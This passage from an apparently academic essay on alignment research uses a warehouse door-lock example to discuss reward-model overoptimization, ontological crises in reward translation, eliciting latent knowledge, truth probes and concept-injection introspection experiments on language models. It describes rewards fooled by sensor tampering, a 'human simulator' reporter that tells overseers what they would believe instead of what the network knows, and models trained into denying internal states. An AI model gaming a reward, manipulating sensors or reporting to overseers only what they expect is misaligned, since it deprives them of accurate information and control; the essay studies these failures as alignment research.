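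These interventions changed the data rather than the internal state, so they show that the features identify influential examples, but not that a reward model uses the features to compute a score. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but if the published score has the right sign, the feature was more active in the chosen responses. Perhaps it responds to refusals that name the harm.

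### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers tune language models to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), cited by Dong and colleagues, measured how these scores diverge from the true reward as this optimization gets stronger. The tuning formula shows how this divergence can happen. Suppose the original model gives one bad response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model scores that response 10 and all others zero.

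| Strength of optimization ($\beta$) | Probability of the bad response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 69% | 6.9 |

If a reward model scores a rare, poor response too high, the error hardly matters before tuning, and a test on typical responses would probably miss it. Tuning then makes that response common because of its high score, so the average score rises as quality falls.

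On the representational reading, the reward model has something like a false belief about this response, and tuning has pushed the model toward that mistake. Developers can correct it with better evidence, such as new comparisons that include the tuned model's responses. On the interpretational reading, the score may accurately summarize what annotators choose. In that case, the developers' mistake was to interpret the score as "good", and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. They need to ask annotators a different question, give them more time, or check the responses in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

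Developers can get evidence about which remedy they need by showing the high-scoring bad responses to the annotators.

| What the annotators do | Score as an estimate of quality | Score as a summary of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the bad response | Wrong | Right |
| Reject the bad response | Wrong | Wrong |

If the annotators reject the bad response, the reward model has failed on both readings, and training it on their new choices should help. If they choose it, more of their choices will only confirm the high score, and the developers need another standard of quality, such as an expert's judgment, to call the response bad. The example of the robot that holds on to the key shows that what annotators compare also has to match how the system will be used. People who see a clip of the robot picking up the key may approve, and only a much longer clip would show them that it never opens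 the door.

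## What a reward refers to when the world model changes

Suppose the developers of the warehouse system write its reward by hand. Its world model has two states for each door, "locked" and "open", and the reward is 1 for "locked" and 0 for "open". Then the system learns that locks can break, and it switches to a model with three states for each door. The bolt can be across while the sensor reads "locked", back while the sensor reads "open", or back while the sensor reads "locked". The old reward function is not defined for any of these states, because its only inputs are the two old ones. The first two new states have obvious counterparts in the old model, but the third, in which the lock is broken, doesn't.

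An agent's ontology is the model in which it describes its surroundings. If the agent changes models, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem as the things we value being missing from better models of the world.

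Developers could avoid the crisis by defining the reward over sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because developers care about the system's surroundings, and the system might manipulate its own sensors.

### New facts or new meanings

On the representational reading, "locked" in the reward means the same thing before and after the change, for example that the bolt is across. The two models represent different worlds, and locks never break in the old one. The system has learned that door 2 isn't locked, so its earlier rewards for that door were mistakes. We repair the reward by working out which new states fit the old meaning of "locked".

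On the interpretational reading, both models describe the same warehouse. The old state "locked" stood for whatever accompanied a locked reading, which covers two of the new states, and the earlier rewards were correct. If the developers want bolted doors, they have to give the reward's term a new meaning, and they can't determine which meaning to choose by learning more about locks.

The system's past behavior can't show which of the two meanings is right, because they agreed as long as every lock worked. With a model like MuZero's, whose hidden states don't have to match anything in the environment, the developers may not even know what the old states stood for.

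### From four cells to five

De Blanc's method translates a reward between two models with finitely many states. Each model gives the probability of every next state after every action, and the probability of every observation in each state. The possible actions and observations stay the same when the model changes. The method looks for a table $\phi$ that translates each new state into probabilities for the old states. The reward for a new state $s$ is then the average of the old rewards:

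$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_i \phi_{is}\, U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

The method chooses $\phi$ together with a second table that translates in the opposite direction. If the pair is good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back gives the same prediction as the new model. The same should work starting from the old model, and the predicted observations should match too. The method picks the pair with the smallest total mismatch.

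In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation matches new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 with old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, and splits the new middle cell almost equally between old cells 2 and 3. The table shows the new rewards for three possible goals.

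| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc discusses only the goal of standing at the right end, where the answer is intuitive. The other rows follow from the same translation but are harder to defend. Old cell 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the middle cell is two steps from the left end, and cell 4 is one step from the right end. The method gives cell 4 the full reward and the middle cell about half, though the original goal gives no reason to prefer either description. If the developers chose cell 3 because it was two steps from a lamp at the left end, the translated reward sends the agent to cell 4 instead of the middle cell.

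The search also introduces arbitrariness. It started from random tables and found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best from 10 runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models.

### Following the sensor or following the bolt

For the door, the method gives a definite answer, but probably not the one the developers want. Lock B's bolt jams open after the first turn of the key. Suppose turning the key is the only action and the sensor reading is the only observation. We can translate both new states with a locked reading as "locked" and the remaining one as "open". In the other direction, we translate "locked" as the jammed state. Every prediction then matches, so the total mismatch is zero. The jammed lock gets the full reward of 1, and translating it any other way would make the predicted readings worse.

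| State of the door | Reward that follows the sensor | Reward that follows the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt across, reads "locked" | 1 | 1 |
| Bolt back, reads "open" | 0 | 0 |
| Bolt back, reads "locked" | 1 | 0 |

A system rewarded for the sensor's reading has no reason to send anyone to repair door 2, and a magnet that makes the sensor read "locked" brings as much reward as a working bolt. If the reward depends on the bolt itself, the system has a reason to repair the lock and to test other doors whose sensors read "locked".

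*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests a way to base a reward on something hidden. The developers describe a variable, and the system looks for a match in whatever model it has learned. In one example, the description is of a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly, and the paper proves that the agent won't manipulate its observations. For the door, the description could be "whatever stops the door from opening". The paper acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the learned model. It could also match more than the developers intended, such as a heavy crate blocking the door.

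### Values stated in someone else's model

A system that learns its reward from people's choices also has to account for their model of the world. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as other people's happiness. A statistical model represents such things as latent variables. People care about how these things are, not just how they seem, so someone who wants a friend to be happy isn't satisfied if the friend only looks happy. But the variable belongs to that person's own world model and may correspond to nothing outside it, as when someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy.

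The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define that correspondence. A system that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model of its own may have no variable for what the person values.

Even a perfectly rational person's choices depend on estimates of these variables, so they can't reveal everything the person values. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but they can't see unreported killings in other worlds. The AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they would have to foresee the effects, and some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering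 wouldn't have fit a premodern person's.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it by video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to what people believed had happened. They describe a person's model as a list of features, each with a weight $R_k$ for how much the person values it:

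$$\text{feedback} = \sum_k e_k R_k, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_k l_k R_k$$

Here $e_k$ is how far the person believes feature $k$ is present, and $l_k$ is how far it really is.

Suppose the features are "the bolt is across" and "the sensor reads locked". A guard looks at the display for door 2, believes both are present, and gives it 10 points. That score determines only the sum of the two features' weights.

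| Weight on the bolt | Weight on the sensor | Guard's feedback | True value of door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the judged cases cover, in a linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. Here one more case is enough. If we show the guard a door that reads "locked" but swings open, and the guard gives it 0, all the weight is on the bolt. The method is theoretical so far and requires knowing what the guard believes.

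### Shared structure

The translation would be easier if different models of the same world had to contain the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one agent can be sure of this. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once its value is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. If Alice can also work out her variable from either observation alone, then any such variable Bob uses determines hers. Without that last condition she has no guarantee, because Bob could use one of the observations as his variable. The temperature of a gas approximately meets the conditions, since we can measure it in any part of the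 container.

For the door, the observations are the sensor reading and the result of a push. If every lock works, each observation reveals the position of the bolt, so any model that explains why they agree has a variable that determines the bolt's position. If locks can break, this exact guarantee no longer holds, but an approximate version does. Suppose doors are bolted half the time, a push always reveals the bolt's position, and the sensor is wrong 1% of the time. By the theorem, Bob's variable then leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the bolt, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. If Bob's variable is the sensor reading itself, it leaves only 0.08 bits, yet it is wrong about every broken lock. The approximate guarantee covers typical doors, so it doesn't help much with the dispute over "locked", which is about the exceptions.

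Variables that meet the conditions don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* argues that this line of work has too few examples and ties them too loosely to the mathematics. The related theory described in *condensation and relevance* also needs further assumptions to get from shared observations to shared concepts.

Experiments on trained networks give some support to the idea of shared structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a common picture of reality as they improve. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between the vectors that different networks assign to texts, without any matched examples. They trained the translator so that a vector translated to another network's version and back would end up close to where it started. For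 some pairs of networks, the translated vector was always closer to the vector of the right text than to those of the other 8,191 texts. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for the worst pairs, and some translations to or from CLIP, which was also trained on images, were not much better than chance. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, joined the first half of one world model to the second half of another, using a small trained network to translate between them. The combined models succeeded at 72% to 90% of planning tasks in one simulated maze, but 0% to 64% in a harder environment. A world model that processed images with an older type of vision network didn't converge with the rest.

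Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after correcting for network size, different networks place the same inputs close together but show little sign of sharing an overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can remove the evidence for such an arrangement, so whether networks share one is still an open question. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more similar to each other than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the networks' design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish what networks represent, which is Newman's objection again.

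For a reward, the most important question is whether networks share concepts with people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier studies. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and word association. The correlation between the models' answers and people's was at most 0.38, compared with over 0.9 between groups of people. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so agreement between networks is poor evidence that they share our concepts. But when the researchers asked for direct ratings of words, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models apparently have much of the information, though they don't use it as people do.

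Concrete concepts may translate better than abstract ones. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that models trained on images and text often matched people's color associations for things like bananas and pumpkins, but not for danger or hope. If this holds more widely, a reward for "locked" should be easier to translate than one for "safe".

### Asking people

The developers could ask the guard whether a jammed lock that reads "locked" counts as locked. This works well for doors because the guard can understand the question. The guard may be reporting what they meant all along, as the representational reading holds, or deciding a case they had never considered. Either answer would give the system a usable reward.

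Working out what a reward refers to is harder when the new world model contains concepts that people don't have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machine concepts only partly overlap with ours, so we need new words for them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with a small language model called Gemma. They added a new word and trained only its vector, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which nobody would guess from the word's English meaning. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of a larger model, Gemini.

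Hewitt and colleagues test a model's explanation of a word by replacing the word with the explanation and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Across seven concepts, longer explanations produced 83% of the intended change on average, while the first synonym produced only 25%. Developers could test "locked" the same way, by replacing it with "the bolt is across" and observing what the system does about door 2.

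People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts. But chess players already agree that the aim is to win, whereas someone who learns a new concept from a warehouse system still has to decide whether to value what it describes.

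### Leaving the reward uncertain

A system could also keep several translations of its reward and give each a probability. Suppose it thinks "locked" is equally likely to follow the bolt or the sensor, with a 50% chance of each. Repairing door 2 subtracts 6 points, and adds 10 if the reward follows the bolt or none if it follows the sensor.

| What the system does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
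| Repairs the lock without asking | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 |
| Asks the guard, at a cost of 1, and repairs the lock only if the bolt matters | 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 1 = 1 |

The uncertain system asks the guard, whereas a system that had settled on one translation would expect no benefit from asking. This reply seems the most promising because it doesn't require the developers to have foreseen broken locks in detail.

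However, the system needs some basis for the 50%. De Blanc suggests that a system might assign probabilities to many models of its surroundings, with the reward translated into each of them in advance. Evidence about the lock can change those probabilities, but not the probability that the reward follows the bolt, since a broken lock is equally likely under either meaning. Only evidence about the developers or the guard can change that probability. The system also needs to consider the right candidate meanings. If the guard cares whether the stock is safe, and the system asks only about bolts and sensors, it may get a clear answer and still leave the skylight open.

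## Whether a system's reports describe its internal states

A guard can also ask the system whether the lock on door 2 is broken. The answer is another output, and training may have shaped it to match what people believe instead of what the network has learned about the lock. Before relying on such answers, the guard needs to know whether they depend on the relevant internal states and whether their words have the usual meaning.

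### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted picture looks best. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A network that correctly predicts the picture after tampering has apparently registered the tampering, even though the picture shows a diamond. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the network's internal state.

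Suppose the warehouse network has learned to predict both the sensor readings and the results of pushing the doors, so its internal state includes a record of each bolt. Developers use a guard's labels to train a reporter to answer "Is the door locked?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up the record of the bolt and puts it into words. The human simulator looks up what the sensor will show and works out what the guard would believe.

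| Door | Network's record of the bolt | Sensor | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | across | locked | yes | yes |
| 3 | back | open | no | no |
| 2 | back | locked | no | yes |

If the training examples are all like doors 1 and 3, both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, which gives no basis for selecting the translator. Mistakes in the labels can give the simulator a lower loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training doors have broken locks and the guard labeled them locked. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, and the translator matches only 990.

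The simulator's "yes" for door 2 is false on the representational reading. Better evidence about the door won't correct it, because the network already records the door's state correctly. On the interpretational reading, the simulator's "locked" means "the guard would think it is locked", so the answer is true. A correct answer about door 1 fits both readings equally well.

Christiano and colleagues try to exclude the second reading by counting a case as a failure only if the system understands the question. They say it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the words. That would show that the network has information about what "locked" ordinarily means. But a human simulator also needs this information to work out what the guard would say, and it can have all of it without using the record of the bolt.

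### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues argue that getting labels from someone who knows more than the guard might not solve the problem. A colleague could secretly break a lock and then label the door correctly, which would penalize a reporter that copies the guard. But training might then produce a reporter that makes the best inference any person could make from the visible evidence. It would check for every fault people can think of, including the broken lock, and fail only on faults that nobody knows about.

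AI assistants might teach the labelers about those faults, but that could take far more computing power than training the original network. The labelers could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. That model might have no variable for diamonds or locks, and the labelers would then face an ontological crisis themselves.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the network's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward without describing the internal state, by using it as a source of random numbers. Suppose a guard would think that any door that reads "locked" has a 5% chance of having a broken lock. The reporter could use some irrelevant activations to pick 5% of those doors at random and answer "not locked" for them.

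Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general result about such training. They distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match the system's own model of it. If $Y$ is the variable in question and $o$ is what the system observes, the answer $y$ is honest if no other value is more probable by the system's own lights:

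$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y'$$

If door 2 is unbolted and a system answers "locked", the answer is wrong. It is still honest if the system gave a 90% chance that the door was bolted, but dishonest if it gave a 5% chance.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor some systems that do perfectly in training over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, though the theorem doesn't imply that this is likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, then every system that does as well as possible is a simulator. This second result is more worrying in practice, because most human graders make predictable mistakes.

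Both results take the dictionary as given. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model has the same variables as the world and that each question clearly names one of them. These assumptions put their work on the representational side, where the only issue is whether the system gives its best estimate of the bolt's position. They leave for later work the question of what honesty would mean when a question is about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model.

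*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on evaluations of varying quality, with the quality included in the input. Developers can then ask the trained model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. In the warehouse example, some labels might come from guards who saw only the sensor reading, others from guards who also had a camera, and others from guards who pushed the door. The network might extrapolate from these labels to the truth about the bolt, or to the judgment of a guard with even more cameras, who would still miss a fault that no camera shows.

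### A tag for truth

The first theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers training methods that depend only on behavior, so it leaves room for methods that look inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, each of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

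- Accuracy: the tag is mostly right about things the network should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the network relies on it as one would rely on a belief.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it is also the easiest to misread. Researchers train probes on settled facts, where nearly all the true sentences are also widely believed, so an accurate probe may be detecting either property. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that early probes handled negation badly. A probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored above 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% on data that included sentences with "not", even after training on other negated sentences.

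More recent probes are much more accurate. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction in one language model's activations and tested it, unchanged, on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. A random true statement scored higher than a random false one 94% to 100% of the time, and fine-tuning didn't weaken the probe. The probe is less reliable for judging a single statement. When the cutoff was set for a 1% false-positive rate, the median detection rate was 50%.

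Coherence depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost everything backward, as if the "not" were absent. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Coherence among probabilities is a stricter requirement, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact agreement with the formal conditions it tested. It suggests measuring how far a network departs from those conditions.

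The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that probes generalize well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but a probe trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to them. A probe trained on another kind of lying scored about 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked on all of them. But a uniform tag would be useful mainly for reading beliefs on new subjects, and researchers can't include a subject in the training data if they don't know the answers.

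To test whether a network uses the tag, researchers change it and observe the effect on the network's output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If changing the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false makes the network recommend the newspaper, the network was probably using the tag as a belief. This is a better test than asking whether the sentence is true, because the change has to affect reasoning about something else. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probes on 16 models using five criteria, including changes to activations. An intervention can show that a tag matters to one task without showing that it functions as a belief in general, and Herrmann and Levinstein found no comprehensive tests of whether it does.

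If a network tags a true sentence "false", it has made a mistake on the representational reading, but on the interpretational reading the tag may stand for something else, such as how widely the sentence is accepted, and be correct. Researchers can sometimes distinguish between these possible meanings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe that distinguished falsehoods people believed in some past era from falsehoods they rejected. Its direction was almost at right angles to that of the truth probe. So the truth probe isn't simply detecting what some group once believed, though the paper warns that it may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

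Even a perfect truth tag would not settle the dispute about door 2, because tagging "door 2 is locked" as true shows only that the network treats the sentence as true under whatever meaning "locked" has in that network.

### Injecting a thought

A probe decodes a network's internal state without relying on the network's own description of it. Language models can also describe their states in words, but their training data includes many descriptions of people's inner lives, and they could produce similar ones without drawing on the states they claim to describe. To check these reports, researchers need a state whose content they already know.

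Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether a model can detect and identify a concept added to its activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey records the model's activations just before it answers a request to talk about bread, and subtracts the average activations for other words. Lindsey then tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials, Lindsey adds the "bread" vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer.

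A trial counts as a success only if the model answers coherently, says yes before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model with "bread" in its activations will tend to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

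Lindsey also tried to rule out simpler explanations. To test whether injections make the model say yes to anything, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and injections didn't increase the number of yeses. To test whether the model says yes to get a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and they produced detections in only 9 of 100 trials.

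In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Successful answers often included details that the experiment provides no way to check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

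In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the word. Its answer therefore depended causally on its earlier internal state, but whether the answer was true depends on the reading. On the representational reading, the claim to have intended the word is false, because a researcher chose it in both cases. On the interpretational reading, "I meant to write it" could mean "my earlier activations fit this word", which is true.

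### Detecting something, then guessing apple

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the trials without one, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The table shows the highest rate at any layer, counting only intelligible answers.

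| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models were detecting the injected concepts imperfectly, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean", but the wrong answers were not related to the injected concepts in this way. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so its guess probably reflects a default answer rather than its internal state.

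Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then come up with its content by other means. They also tested putting the injected word into a model's earlier reply, where "Ok" would normally be. This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's psychology research, who notice something real and then make up an explanation.

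The controls gave less clear results than Lindsey's. At one layer and strength where injections worked well, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and it answered yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injected thoughts, but they are high enough that a single "yes" is weak evidence.

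*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Some features respond to many kinds of injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on different features in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's division. The paper also tested OLMo-3.1-32B at different stages of training. Early versions often reported injections that hadn't happened. The model detected injections reliably only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and it did so whatever subjects the pairs covered.

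On a teleosemantic account, which holds that selection determines content, the features can't have acquired the function of carrying information about injections, because nobody was injecting concepts during this training. They more likely have some other function, perhaps registering a mismatch between an internal state and the conversation, and injections happen to trigger them.

A model's denials depend on training too. Removing the activity associated with refusing requests made Gemma detect about six times as many injections, though its rate of false claims also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an injection, though its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported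 rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its rate of false claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model may say "I don't detect anything" because training made that its default answer, even when its internal states contain the information.

The same document also increased the information in the model's guesses about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model was not just responding to generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not the model has recognized it.

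### "Injected" or just "unusual"

In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds trials on which the first claim is false but the second may be true. On these trials, the researchers injected nothing into the activations. Instead, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, which might put the model in an unusual state.

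Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labeled these trials as injections when their only options were "injection" and "no injection". Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still mostly chose injection and did little better than chance overall, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better.

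On the representational reading, Llama's answers to the altered prompts are false alarms, while on the interpretational reading, its "injected" means something like "unusual" and the answers may be true. The second reading fits the original experiment and the two-option trials well. It is harder to apply to Qwen-3-32B, which reported injections when given two options but mostly reported nothing when given three. By Chalmers's test, answers that change this much with the wording of the question suggest there is no stable belief to translate.

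Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models predict labels based on their own activations. In one, a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Researchers measure how strongly each answer registers inside the model, sort the results into three groups, and ask the model to predict the group. Llama 3-70B predicted the correct group for its learned answer 46% of the time. A simple classifier that had only the model's initial vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore succeed without using its later states, perhaps from how common the names are.

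One check on any self-report is whether an outside observer could have predicted it. If a guard could predict the warehouse system's description of its internal state by reading the sensor log, a correct description would be no evidence that the system had examined that state. The report would lack what Singh and colleagues call privileged access. They also require the report to come from a state that represents another internal state, and accuracy can't establish that it does. A model that labels a review as favorable uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would say it is describing them.

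### Training models to describe their states

Developers can also train models to describe themselves accurately. In a study described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, then asked them how much each factor mattered. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't work out the answers from general knowledge, but their reports were still accurate. This is good evidence that training can produce reliable reports of how a system makes choices. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during fine-tuning instead of monitoring their choices as they made them.

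*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes training a single extra vector to improve Gemma's reports of injected concepts. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with the right name rose by 55, with no increase in false claims. The untrained model was apparently capable of much better reports than it gave.

Checking each part of such reports separately shows how often they are wrong. The table gives results for Gemma at a moderate injection strength, before and after removing the refusal activity.

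| Version of Gemma | Detected the injection | Detected and named it | Share of detections with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.8% | 4.6% | 43% |
| Without refusal activity | 63.8% | 24.1% | 38% |

In both versions, the model failed to identify the correct concept in more than half of the cases where it correctly detected an injection. A developer who tested only detection would greatly overestimate how well the model describes what was injected.

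A separate network can describe a system's internal states in place of the system itself. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained language models as general-purpose explainers of activations. Such an explainer is a reporter, so it has the reporter problem too. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the explainer could recover the topic and give a plausible answer about it, much as the human simulator does. Researchers can test for this by comparing the explainer with a network that sees only the text, or by changing the state while keeping the text the same and checking whether the explanation changes in the right way. The test that Hewitt and colleagues used on new words goes further. They replaced the word with its explanation to check whether the explanation has the same effects as the word.

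All these checks work best for states that researchers have created or already understand. Injecting the concept "bread" activates it but doesn't give the model a belief about bread. Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from stored ones, which it would hold in its weights. A model could become very good at detecting what is active and still report inaccurately what it has stored about door 2.

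Singh and colleagues give an example of how simple a reliable reporting system can be. A short program could measure the size of a network's activations and print "my activations were altered" whenever they exceed a limit. If injections usually push the activations over the limit, the program detects injections well, and the link between the state and the sentence is direct. The program could therefore serve as an alarm. But someone who takes the sentence in its ordinary sense will draw further conclusions, for instance that an intruder has had access to the network. The program's record of detecting injections doesn't support that conclusion when an unusual question alone has pushed the activations over the limit.

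## What a system's statements commit it to

If a colleague raises a false alarm, we can ask for an explanation and perhaps stop relying on them. It is less clear what we can ask of a language model. Philosophers disagree about whether its sentences mean anything and whether they commit the model to anything.

### Whether the sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises: that a string of letters has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

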